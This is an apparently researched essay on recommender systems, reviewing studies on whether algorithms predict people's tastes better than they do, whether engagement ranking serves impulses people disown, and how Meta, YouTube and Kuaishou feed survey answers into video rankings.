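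*Listening to algorithms* (2024) compares consulting AI about one's own mind with using algorithms in criminal law. In both cases, people feel entitled to be treated as exceptions to the algorithm's verdict. The paper defends this feeling by appealing to agentialism, roughly the view that people have authority about their own attitudes because they make up their minds instead of just observing them.

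These arguments explain why a prediction can't replace a person's judgment, but a system can still predict that judgment. YouTube and Meta already try to predict what people would say in surveys. On Friday, a system might correctly predict that a man will regret the series he is looking forward to watching all weekend. The system would be right earlier than he was, but only because its prediction matched his own judgment on Monday.

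Brown gives an example of how someone else's insight can help a person reach such a verdict. A mother asks her son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. She may foresee his reaction better than he does, and her question gives him something to think about. Brown believes a recommender system can also help people understand themselves, provided it explains its recommendations. Without an explanation, a man who keeps being shown videos about divorce might conclude that something is wrong with his marriage, when the system recommended them only because he had watched one to the end.

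### Strangers' reports and other people's jokes

The best evidence that a recommender system could know people's preferences better than they do is that people often misjudge how much they will like an outcome. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that students overestimated how happy or unhappy their dormitory assignments would make them, and that professors overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after being denied tenure.

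Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) describes two experiments in which the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested whether people predict their own feelings better by relying on somebody else's experience. In one, women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph, while others learned only how much a woman they had never met had enjoyed dating him. In the other, people predicted how they would feel about negative feedback on their personality. Some read the feedback, while others learned only how a stranger had felt on receiving it.

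In both experiments, the people who knew only the stranger's reaction made more accurate predictions. Most people expected the opposite result. The samples were small, with 25 students in the dating experiment and 88 in the other, according to the abstract quoted in Bownds (2009), *The surprising power of neighborly advice*. Many recommenders likewise rely on other people's reactions, though they can pick people whose past ratings resemble the user's.

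The stranger had never met the woman whose enjoyment her report helped predict, so it would be odd to say that she knew that woman's preferences better than the woman did. Her report was useful because the two women reacted similarly to the same man. The more accurate forecasts also came from the women themselves, once they had better information.

In a passage Bownds quotes, Gilbert and colleagues say that a stranger's report should be more accurate than a person's own imagination when people differ little from one another and imagine their reactions badly, and less accurate when the reverse holds. They say nobody knows which case is more typical of everyday life, so the result can't simply be applied to films.

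Outside the laboratory, people also usually have both kinds of information. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, point out that someone can read how much critics enjoyed a film and also know who stars in it. They asked people to imagine living with kidney disease for a year and to predict how happy they would be. Some read a description of the disease, some learned that ten patients rated their happiness at 6.5 out of 9 on average, and some got both. The people who got both made predictions between those of the other two groups. Even those who saw only the patients' average predicted less happiness for themselves than the patients reported. So people use others' experience but discount it, which leaves room for a system that gives it more weight. (Nobody in the study went on to develop the disease, so Walsh and Ayton had to take the patients' average as the correct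 answer.)

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared a recommender with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. The recommender was more accurate than strangers, friends and family. Cass Sunstein described an early version of the research in a Valley News column (2016). In one study, 61 pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives, rated the same 12 jokes. Each person then saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. The recommender did the same task using ratings from 454 people, and was more accurate.

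The humans in this contest were predicting someone else's taste, so the result shows only that a statistical model may predict which jokes a woman will find funny better than her husband can. It doesn't show that the model can do this better than she can. Jokes would be a poor way to test that, because she can hardly predict her reaction to a joke without reading it, and by then she has already reacted. Films are more suitable, since people can know a good deal about a film without having seen it.

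### When people forecast their own ratings

Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on MovieLens. They start from a simple account of a rating:

$$\text{rating} = \text{film's appeal} + \text{member's generosity} + \text{personal match} + \text{noise}$$

A system with millions of ratings can estimate very well how much people generally like a popular film and how generously an active member rates, but it can estimate how well the film suits her only as far as past ratings reveal it. The member may also know that she disliked the trailer, or that she loves a director whose films she has never rated. Neither she nor the system can foresee the noise in her rating, such as the effect of her mood on the night.

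From March 2023 to May 2024, Aridor and colleagues showed MovieLens members eight films at a time on the site's homepage and asked them to forecast their ratings for any they hadn't seen and say how sure they were. Each set had three films drawn at random from a broad pool, four from the recommender's top hundred for that member, and one from recent releases. Members made 26,020 forecasts. In 551 cases, involving 277 members, they rated the film at least a day later. The one-day minimum matters because many faster ratings came within half an hour, too soon for anyone to have watched a film.

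Chen and colleagues compared the forecasts with the site's own predictions and with three models they trained. Matrix factorization represents each member's tastes and each film's qualities as sets of numbers, and predicts ratings from how well they match. The item-neighborhood model uses the member's ratings of similar films. The combined model uses all the other predictions, along with facts such as a film's age and genre. The models learned from up to 33 million ratings, including all those the member had made before the forecast.

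| Source of the forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Item neighborhood | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

The members' forecasts were clearly closer to their later ratings than any model's. They also contained information the models lacked, since adding a member's forecast to everything the combined model used cut its squared error by 26%. Adding all the machine information to the member's forecast and stated certainty improved accuracy by too little to distinguish from chance. A member's earlier forecasts about other films didn't replace her forecast about the film being predicted, so the system couldn't collect her forecasts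 once and reuse them for new films.

The bottom row of the table helps explain why this result differs from that of the dating experiment. A film's average rating, which combines thousands of strangers' reports, correlated only 0.25 with the rating a member later gave it. Among films that people choose to watch, tastes apparently differ enough that a person's own expectations predict their rating better than the crowd's average does.

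The choice of films partly explains MovieLens's low score. Most of the 551 films came from its top hundred for the member, so its predictions for nearly all of them were similar, which makes a high correlation hard to get. On the 60 films from the broad pool, its correlation rose to 0.54, though the members' rose to 0.84. Still, a recommender's main job is to choose among good candidates, and MovieLens did that poorly.

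Members' own forecasts and the trained models perform much more similarly when the task is to put one person's films in order, as a ranked screen must. Only 77 members later gave at least two films different ratings. Their forecasts ordered 72% of pairs correctly, against 64% to 67% for the models. This difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few members, a real advantage of several points is also possible. Most of the members' remaining advantage in this group came from predicting how high their ratings would be overall rather than which films they would prefer, though this too could be due to chance.

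The models were also about as accurate as members' own forecasts where they had the most data. In 238 cases, members said they hadn't seen a film they had rated at least a month earlier, typically about four years earlier. These were mostly older films with many ratings, and the members were heavy users of the site. Members' forecasts correlated 0.67 with their old ratings, compared with 0.70 for matrix factorization and 0.73 for the item-neighborhood model. By contrast, for the third of films in the main sample with the fewest ratings, the correlation was 0.65 for members' forecasts and 0.41 for matrix factorization.

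The forgotten films also make it less likely that members rated films to match their own forecasts, because those ratings already existed when the forecasts were made and the two still agreed well. It is harder to rule out that the forecasts were accurate about members' ratings but not about their enjoyment. A member who gives serious films high ratings out of respect will probably forecast high ratings for them too.

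The trained models were standard ones. Chen and colleagues didn't test recommenders built on language models, such as those Netflix and X now describe, and these might do better. For now, the study is good evidence against the general claim that systems are better than people themselves at predicting what those people will like.

A platform often can't use the better forecast, though, because members ignored nearly all the prompts. Identifying the films where asking would help most is also difficult. When Chen and colleagues used a model to pick the quarter of films where a member's forecast should help most, they captured 36% of the total gain in accuracy, compared with 25% for picking films at random.

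### The films that were never watched

The study includes a film only if the member later rated it. If the subscriber predicted 4.5 stars for her documentary but never watched it, the comparison would exclude her prediction. Films that people expect to like but never watch are the most important cases for studying the gap between plans and choices.

People mostly watch what they expect to like. Members later rated 10.2% of the films for which they had forecast five stars, but only 0.6% of those for which they had forecast one. This selection could make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose people forecast four stars for 100 documentaries, then watch ten and give those an average of four stars. Their forecasts would look perfect. But if they would have given the other 90 only three stars, the average for all 100 would be 3.1, almost a full star below the forecast.

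Chen and colleagues adjusted for selection by giving more weight to rated films that resembled the unrated ones, for example in the member's forecast and the film's popularity. The members' lead remained. But the adjustment assumes that when films are alike in these respects, people would give the ones they didn't rate the same ratings as the ones they did. The assumption fails if the subscriber skips the documentary because she suspects it will bore her, even though she told the site she would love it.

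The data also don't show which films people meant to watch, because a high forecast for a film doesn't mean the person planned to watch it. MovieLens doesn't stream films, so it can't record films that members watched but didn't rate. The DVD rental study has the opposite limitation, since it recorded customers' queues but not how much they enjoyed the films.

Chen and colleagues suggest a study in which people forecast their reactions to films and then watch the ones researchers assign. To cover all three kinds of prediction, it could work like this:

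1. Subscribers forecast their ratings for a list of films, say which ones they plan to watch in the next month, and separately say which ones they expect to end up watching. The system makes its own predictions for the same list.
2. They use the service as usual for a month, while the researchers record what it shows them and what they watch.
3. The researchers pick some of the planned but unwatched films at random and pay people to watch them.
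4. After every film, chosen or assigned, people rate it. A week later they say whether they are glad they spent the evening on it.

Asking people separately what they plan to watch and what they expect to watch would show whether they are wrong about what they will do or already know they won't follow their plans. Their reactions to the assigned films would show whether the plans were good. If people rate the neglected documentaries as highly as they forecast, and are glad a week later that they watched them, then it was a mistake for the system to treat those films as unwanted, even though it correctly predicted that people would skip them. If the documentaries disappoint them, there was good reason to discount the plan.

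Someone paid to watch a documentary when she is exhausted may rate it lower than she would have on an evening she picked, so the researchers should let some people choose the evening and assign it at random for others. They should also leave some subscribers out of the first step, because asking people about a film can draw their attention to it and change what they watch.

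## Does ranking by behavior serve impulses that people disown?

People sometimes click on things and later say they didn't want them. Critics of engagement ranking often explain this by saying that feeds serve people's impulses instead of their intentions. That explanation combines three claims: people disown some of what they do on a platform, ranking by behavior gives them more of it, and this happens because the data is mostly quick, automatic reactions. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, someone can waste hours on a chronological feed, which doesn't rank by behavior.

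### Paying to be stopped

People who trust behavior tend to discount complaints about time spent online, because complaining requires no sacrifice. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for evidence that did require one. In spring and summer 2020, they recruited American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The 1,933 people in the analysis had been spending an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

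A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits, which took effect the next day. When time ran out, the app blocked them, and most couldn't override the block immediately. Without being paid to, 89% set at least one limit that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks of the study. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks.

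The participants also predicted their own use fairly well. Those without limits or other incentives underestimated it by only 6 minutes a day, so they expected most of their overuse.

To measure habit, the researchers also paid some people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day. These people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

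Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model. They estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31%, if they had no self-control problems, meaning that they never used the apps more than they would have chosen in advance. The estimate is larger than the 22 minutes saved by the limits because using an app less today weakens the habit and so reduces use later. The two figures fit together if each minute saved eventually saves a further 0.54 minutes:

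$$22 + 12 + 6.4 + 3.5 + \dots = \frac{22}{1 - 0.54} \approx 48$$

The 31% therefore depends on the model, while the 16% reduction was observed directly in the experiment. One of the model's main assumptions, that the limits removed self-control problems completely, makes the estimate conservative. But the researchers helped people set limits that matched their ideal screen time, and they expect that offering the feature alone would have had less effect.

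People also vary widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The brief puts the harm from overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States, and cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans benefits worth $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. So people can spend more time on an app than they intended and still be better off with it, as the two-system model predicts.

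This is good evidence that people disown some of the time they spend, but it doesn't show that ranking is the cause. After Facebook, the app that participants restricted most was the web browser, ahead of YouTube and Instagram. People can open Facebook in a browser, but they can also spend hours there reading about holiday homes without any feed. The experiment also took place before short videos spread across the platforms, so the figures for today's apps could be quite different.

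### Articles for the actual and the ideal reader

A time limit doesn't show which items a person would rather not have seen. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (June 2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues had 898 people rate 52 posts of news articles for how much they "actually" wanted to read each one and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers then used these ratings to train models of both kinds of preference. The paper doesn't date its data.

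In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants said how likely they were to read 42 of the articles now or save them for later. The models used these answers to predict which of the ten remaining articles each person would actually want most and which they would ideally want most. Each participant got one of these two articles or one chosen at random. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the actual model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

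Participants said whether they would choose the recommended article, but everyone then read it. The table compares the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. Ratings run from 1 to 7.

| | Article for actual preference | Article for ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Time well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
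| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The results show a conflict between what people enjoy and what they consider worthwhile. But people who read the articles chosen for their actual preferences enjoyed them more, and rated the use of their time only just below the middle of the scale. "Disowned" seems too strong a word for a story that a reader enjoys and considers neither a good nor a bad use of two minutes.

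Just 40% of people chose the article matched to their ideals, even though the only alternative was a random one from a set of ten. On a real platform, most of the other 60% would have scrolled past it. People who had turned the article down benefited from reading it about as much as those who had chosen it, which suggests that the 60% would have gained from it too, but a platform can't make them read it.

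Both models also learned from what people said, since "actual" preferences came from ratings rather than clicks. People could therefore report what attracted them as well as what they wished attracted them. This makes it hard to treat every click as an impulse and every survey answer as an intention, because a survey that asks "How much do you want to read this?" may well collect impulses.

The comparison also leaves out the people for whom both models would have picked the same article, who made up half of the group of 898. Khambatta and colleagues had chosen the ten candidate articles for the large gap between their actual and ideal ratings, so the models would presumably agree more often on an ordinary set of articles.

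People's willingness to use the service again rose by only 0.18 points, and they gave that answer after one article. This result gives a platform some reason to test such recommendations, but it doesn't show that people would keep coming back for them.

### What Twitter's ranking added

Testing whether a real ranking system gives people more of what they don't want requires comparing it with another feed for the same person. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for 806 American Twitter users between February 11 and 27, 2023. A browser extension hid each person's ranked feed while it copied the first ten tweets. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed together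 in random order.

Comparing the feeds this way separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people choose to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts in both feeds, so only the difference between the feeds reflects the ranking.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Of the political tweets, 62% expressed anger in the ranked feed, compared with 52% in the chronological one. The ranked feed was also more partisan and more hostile to people's political opponents, and its political tweets left readers feeling slightly worse about those opponents.

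Someone may want to read an angry tweet about a war, so none of this shows that people disowned the tweets. The more relevant question was whether they wanted to see tweets like these on Twitter. Overall, they rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. The results therefore support the claim that ranking serves unwanted content for political tweets, but not for the feed as a whole.

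The slight overall preference is still surprising, because Twitter users saw far fewer posts a day when the company kept them on a chronological feed. The two results aren't directly comparable, since a small improvement in each tweet could lead someone to read many more. But if people had valued the ranked tweets much more, the survey should have shown it.

The answers about political tweets may also be less considered than they seem. Participants judged about twenty tweets in a row, answering several questions on each. The paper lists the question about wanting similar tweets after those about anger and hostility. If participants saw the questions in that order, they may have felt awkward saying they wanted more tweets like the ones they had just labeled hostile. But thinking about a tweet's tone first could also have made their answers more considered.

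Milli and colleagues' participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The comparison covers only the first ten tweets in each feed at one moment, and X has replaced the ranking system since then. Ranking may also have already led people to follow angrier accounts, in which case the comparison understates ranking's effect.

### Rude posts and curious readers

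Unlike the Twitter study, an experiment on toxic posts removed content and recorded what people did. In the summer of 2022, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jesse McCrosky, Mateusz Stalinski and a co-author asked 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid posts and comments from a random group of these users if an algorithm predicted that at least two people in ten would find the content rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. One of the researchers described the results in 2025 in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

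These users spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook and saw and clicked on fewer ads there. A combined measure of engagement across all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. They replaced part of the lost time with time on other sites, such as Reddit. The platforms' algorithms kept selecting as much toxic content for them as before, so engagement fell because posts were hidden, not because the ranking changed.

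If more engagement meant that people were better off, this result would suggest that rude posts are good for them. To check, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts. People who find the posts unpleasant should ask for more, so this measure is useful because it doesn't rely on clicks or on opinions given with nothing at stake.

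By that measure, some toxic posts made people worse off. Toxic posts reliably made people curious, but didn't reliably make them reluctant to read more such posts. Impulse therefore conflicts with intention for only some toxic posts, and a platform can't tell which ones from the number of people who open the comments.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that rude posts hold people's attention everywhere. It reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a network for neighbors. In the later one, from 2023 and 2024, the company scored posts and comments as people wrote them and filtered offensive ones from the main feed. People saw less offensive content, but filtering didn't change how much they took part, how often they visited or how much offensive content they wrote. Quarrels between neighbors may hold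 people's attention less than quarrels about national politics, or the filters may have removed too little to change behavior.

The extension experiment also found that people wrote less toxic posts when they saw fewer toxic posts, and ProMarket describes toxicity as contagious. In another large experiment, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), participants shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts overall, and to a lesser extent because they became less likely to share toxic content. That doesn't explain why the posts people wrote themselves became milder, but it makes a drop in toxic sharing weak evidence of a change in what people want.

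Ranking can't be the only source of the attraction either, because low-quality posts also do well without it. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analyzed over 10 million posts with links to news sites from seven platforms in January 2024. Among posts by the same person, links to the lowest-quality sites drew about 7% more likes and reshares than links to the highest-quality ones, so popular accounts can't explain the difference. The pattern held on Mastodon, which doesn't rank posts by engagement.

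On X, the only one of the seven platforms with data on views, quality was much less closely related to views than to engagement. People reacted more to low-quality links, but X didn't show those links to proportionally more people. The data is observational, so it can't show why people react more to such links. It suggests that the taste for them exists before any algorithm learns it, and that ranking can follow that taste more or less closely.

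### Films chosen against the clock

Testing the third claim, that automatic behavior is what distorts rankings, requires an experiment that changes how quickly people choose. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) reports one on people's favoritism toward their own group. The same researchers ran the audit that found bias in Facebook's News Feed in India but not in its friend suggestions.

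Researchers asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of 42, each recommended by a stranger. They randomly assigned the strangers' names, which suggested race and gender. One group had five minutes, with a clock counting down in milliseconds. The other had fifteen minutes and a slower clock. The rushed group took 3.8 minutes on average and the other group 5.7, so the rushed condition probably worked more by making people feel hurried than by depriving them of time they needed.

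People chose films more often when the name suggested someone from their own group, by about 1 percentage point when unrushed and 3 points when rushed. Agan and colleagues then trained one recommender on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones. The recommender trained on rushed choices moved films recommended by the person's own group 2.7 places higher than the others, while the one trained on unrushed choices moved them about 1 place higher. These results fit the claim well, because the films and names were the same and only the pressure differed.

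A second experiment, with 753 white men, gives weaker support. Their choices showed no significant favoritism in either condition, and the estimate was slightly lower when they were rushed. Yet the recommender trained on rushed choices again favored the men's own group more than the other recommender did, by 3.3 places compared with 1.9. Agan and colleagues explain that a recommender averages over many choices, which makes a small bias easier to detect, and that ranking can turn small differences in choices into large differences in position. This could explain why both recommenders were biased, but not why the one trained on rushed choices was more biased when the rushed men weren't. A chance pattern in the training data would also appear in every ranking the recommender produced.

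A third experiment showed how a small bias can grow. Another 757 white men chose films under time pressure, some from a randomly ordered list and others from a list ordered by the recommender trained on rushed choices. That recommender placed films from their own group about 8 places higher. The men's preference for their own group's films was about 1 percentage point with the random list and about 4 with the ranked one. The ranking could have caused this difference without making the men more biased, because people pick more from the top of any list. But a platform trained on these new choices would learn a stronger preference than the one it started with.

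The American part of the Facebook audit, like the Indian part, dates from March to October 2020. During video calls, 662 users looked at the first 60 posts in their feeds and rated how much they wanted to see each post that came from a friend or another person. An interviewer noted the poster's apparent race. Among posts that users wanted equally, those by people of their own race ranked 1.19 places higher. That is a small difference in a list of 60, but the feed followed users' stated wishes only loosely. Posts that users wanted more by one standard deviation ranked just 1.69 places higher, so the difference associated with race was about 70% as large.

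In a separate survey, 300 users said they put more thought into adding friends than into reacting to posts. This fits the audit's results, which detected no bias in friend suggestions in either the United States or India.

People may have rated posts by friends of other races generously because an interviewer was watching. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked had guessed. They add that the same politeness should have affected the results for friend suggestions. This second reply is weaker, because the researchers asked how familiar each suggested person was, not how much the user wanted to be friends, and people have little reason to be polite about whether they recognize somebody. Still, politeness is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since none of the participants who were asked had guessed the topic.

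### When people mean what they say

On Facebook, a feed that followed people's stated wishes would show them more of their friends from other groups. The Twitter study found the opposite for politics. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, scored each 1, 0 or −1 depending on whether the person wanted to see more like it, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and happier than those in the ranked feed. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the new feed dropped tweets from the other side. The new feed also had fewer attacks on the reader's side, but about the same share of its political tweets attacked the other side.

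The opposite results make sense if one separates what people do quickly from what they say they want.

| | Friends' posts on Facebook | Political tweets on Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by behavior | Favors the user's own group | Adds tweets from the other side |
| What users say they want | Both groups about equally | More from their own side |
| Switching to stated wishes | More from the other group | Less from the other side |

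The stated wishes differ because people judge these loyalties differently. Few people think they should pay less attention to a friend because of her race or religion, so that bias is easy to disown. But many people think their political opponents are wrong and are willing to say they would rather not hear from them. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty involves deliberate preferences as well as automatic ones.

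The behavior differs too. A person can skip a friend's holiday photos without noticing that she skips some friends' photos more than others'. A tweet from the other party may instead provoke her to stop, read the replies and write one herself, all of which counts as engagement. Tweets from the other side made up 16% of political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 11% in the chronological one. Ranking by automatic reactions can therefore show people either less of another group or more of it.

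The selection of tweets may also have affected the result. About half came from the engagement ranking, so the ones from the other side may have been unusually hostile. Someone who rejects an insult from an opponent might welcome a civil argument, but her twenty tweets may not have included one. The study can't show how people would respond to a wider selection.

Even with those tweets, a feed based on people's answers could be made less hostile. Suppose a reader wants more tweets like 13 of her 20. A feed of ten has to leave out three of those 13, and her answers don't determine which. Milli and colleagues first broke such ties at random. When they instead broke ties by leaving out tweets hostile to political opponents, the feed contained far less hostility than either the ranked or the chronological feed, without showing people more tweets from their own side. This rule adds a value that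 the reader may not share, but it never replaces a tweet she wanted with one she wanted less.

"Impulse against intention" therefore fits some conflicts much better than others. It fits best when people use their phones for longer than they planned and pay for help to stop, because both their plan and their later behavior suggest they didn't want the extra time. It fits the angry political tweets less well, because the only evidence of intention there is one quick answer per tweet. For much of what people see, the two signals agree, as when someone both ideally and actually wants to read the same article, so a recommender doesn't have to choose between them.

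A reader who calmly asks for a feed without tweets from the other party isn't acting on an impulse she disowns. A platform that shows her those tweets because she argues with them is overruling her stated wish. Someone might object that removing them, as she asked, leaves her knowing less about half the country. That may be a good objection, but she hasn't made it herself, and the person making it has to defend it as a view about what citizens should see.

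## Do surveys free a platform from engagement?

If a reader argues with tweets she says she doesn't want, a platform can rank posts by her predicted survey answers as well as her behavior. Meta, YouTube and the Chinese video company Kuaishou all do this to some degree, and all report success. But they also check how each change affects people's use of the app. If a platform keeps only the survey-based changes that bring people back, behavior still indirectly decides what it shows.

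### How an answer enters the ranking

In January 2026, Meta described User True Interest Survey, a model it uses to rank Facebook Reels. Survey answers affect the ranking in six steps.

1. Each day, the system picks some viewing sessions at random and shows one question in the feed: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. Meta weights the answers to correct for who was asked and who responded. If a group made up 20% of viewers but only 10% of respondents, for example, each of its answers would count double.
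3. It reduces each answer to yes or no, which makes the answers easier to model and removes some noise.
4. It trains a small model to predict the yes or no. The inputs include predictions that the main ranking system already makes about what the viewer will do, along with facts about the video and her past behavior.
5. The result, a probability, becomes one more term in the ranking score. Videos with a high probability move up modestly and those with a low one move down.
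6. Meta compares people who get the new ranking with people who don't. This test covered more than 10 million users.

Viewers have almost never answered the survey question about a video the system is about to rank for them, so the small model has to predict their answers from other evidence, much of it behavioral. Suppose the main system expects a viewer to watch two videos for the same length of time, but thinks she is more likely to follow the creator of the second. If people who follow a video's creator tend to say the video matches their interests, the second video gets the higher score. The survey changes how the platform interprets her behavior, but the platform still uses that behavior to guess her answer.

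Meta compared the model's predictions with those of the rules it had previously used to infer people's interests.

| | Earlier rules | True Interest model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, yes or no | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The 48.3% figure applies only to Meta's earlier rules, not to engagement signals in general. The model that outperformed those rules uses predicted engagement as an input.

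These figures also make it possible to work out how often people said yes. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, *P* the precision, *R* the recall and *b* the share of videos that people said matched their interests, then the errors consist of missed matches and false ones:

$$1 - A = b(1-R) + bR\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right)$$

Both columns give a *b* of about 0.39, so people said no to about 61% of the videos in the comparison, though some of these may be lukewarm answers that Meta counted as a no. A rule that answered no for every video would therefore have been right slightly more often than the earlier rules.

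In the live test, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. The better ratings show that the model's predictions work in practice, but some improvement was likely because Meta had trained the model on the same survey question. The rise in engagement is more informative because it means Meta didn't have to choose between engagement and ratings. Every use of the model that Meta describes also improved the company's main retention measure. The test therefore doesn't show what Meta would have done if people had rated the videos more highly but used Facebook less.

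### Surveys at Kuaishou and YouTube

Survey answers are so rare that they can easily have little effect on a model trained on all the data at once. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Kuaishou. The platform shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views, and people respond to fewer than 2% of these surveys, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. The researchers reserved a small part of the model for survey answers, so that behavioral data couldn't overwrite it, and then trained the main ranking to match it more closely.

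During a seven-day test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, and watch time rose by 0.6% and 0.5%. The company's seven-day retention measure rose by about 0.04% in both.

But the survey's design makes answers and behavior more likely to agree. It appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so it misses people who leave at once. Li and colleagues also validated the survey against behavior. People who said they were satisfied with a video had engaged with it more than they usually did, and dissatisfied people had engaged less. This is a sensible way to check that people aren't tapping at random, but a survey whose answers often contradicted behavior would have done badly on it, and those contradictions are the main reason to ask people anything.

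YouTube has reported a gain that may not have depended on more engagement. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) treats watch time, likes, dislikes, skips and survey answers on YouTube Shorts as imperfect measures of a hidden value. Its model first estimates how much of a response is predictable from factors other than whether the video suited the viewer, such as the video's length or how readily she likes videos. From the rest, it estimates how much she consumes, how actively she responds and whether her response is positive or negative. The ranking score leaves out how actively she responds, because an active response can be hostile.

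Over 14 days, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. The "guardrail" metrics, which a platform monitors to check that a change doesn't harm them, stayed about the same. Chang and colleagues don't name the guardrails or explain how YouTube measures enjoyment, so the result is only suggestive. But it points to a more limited role for behavior, in which the platform aims for enjoyment and checks only that other measures don't get worse.

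### Asking people whether they will come back

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that retention is hard to optimize in part because return visits are infrequent and delayed, and because a platform can attribute them only partly to any one recommendation. A survey answer that predicts return visits is therefore very useful to a platform.

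In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared three survey questions on a large social media platform in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They showed each question separately, right after a video, whether or not the person had skipped it. They then added the answers to a model that already used 28 days of each person's history, that day's activity and facts about the video. The model predicted whether the person would watch more than a minimal amount of recommended video the next day.

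| Question added to the model | Answers collected | Correct predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.0% | 0.830 |
| Was the video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% | 0.828 |
| How far does it match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% | 0.838 |
| How likely are you to come back for more posts like it? | 63,708 | 83.0% | 0.860 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who came back than to one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only the question about coming back, which the researchers call Retentive Relevance, improved the predictions significantly.

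As expected, asking people whether they will come back helps predict whether they do, but it doesn't show whether they are glad they watched. Someone who opens an app every evening and wishes she didn't can truthfully answer "very likely". In the experiment on digital addiction, people foresaw most of their own overuse, so people can predict their use well without approving of it. Someone about to spend a day on a plane may also answer "unlikely" after a video she loved.

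The researchers wanted people to notice this difference. They interviewed eight people about the wording, and nearly all could tell the new question apart from the other two. The interviewees distinguished judging whether a video was good from predicting whether they would come back for more like it.

Still, the answers overlap a good deal. Bakhshi and colleagues averaged each person's answers within each type of content. They found that answers about coming back correlated at 0.63 with answers about whether a video was worth the time, and at 0.58 with answers about interests. The correlation between coming back and being worth the time averaged 0.69 for content such as motivation, learning and do-it-yourself, but only 0.51 for celebrities, technology and fashion. A ranking based on intentions to return would therefore be a weaker guide to what people find worthwhile in the second group.

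Meta then trained a model to predict these answers and used it to adjust the ranking score. A video gets a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, and a penalty that grows the further the chance falls below 0.38. In between, its score stays the same.

In a 14-day test, visits per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, that is one extra visit about every eleven months. Complaints fell by much more, with reports of offending content down 1.36% and uses of "Not interested" down 2.6%. People have to go out of their way to complain, so the drop in complaints is better evidence than the tiny rise in visits that the ranking served them well. The researchers say their results don't establish any longer-term effect on value to users.

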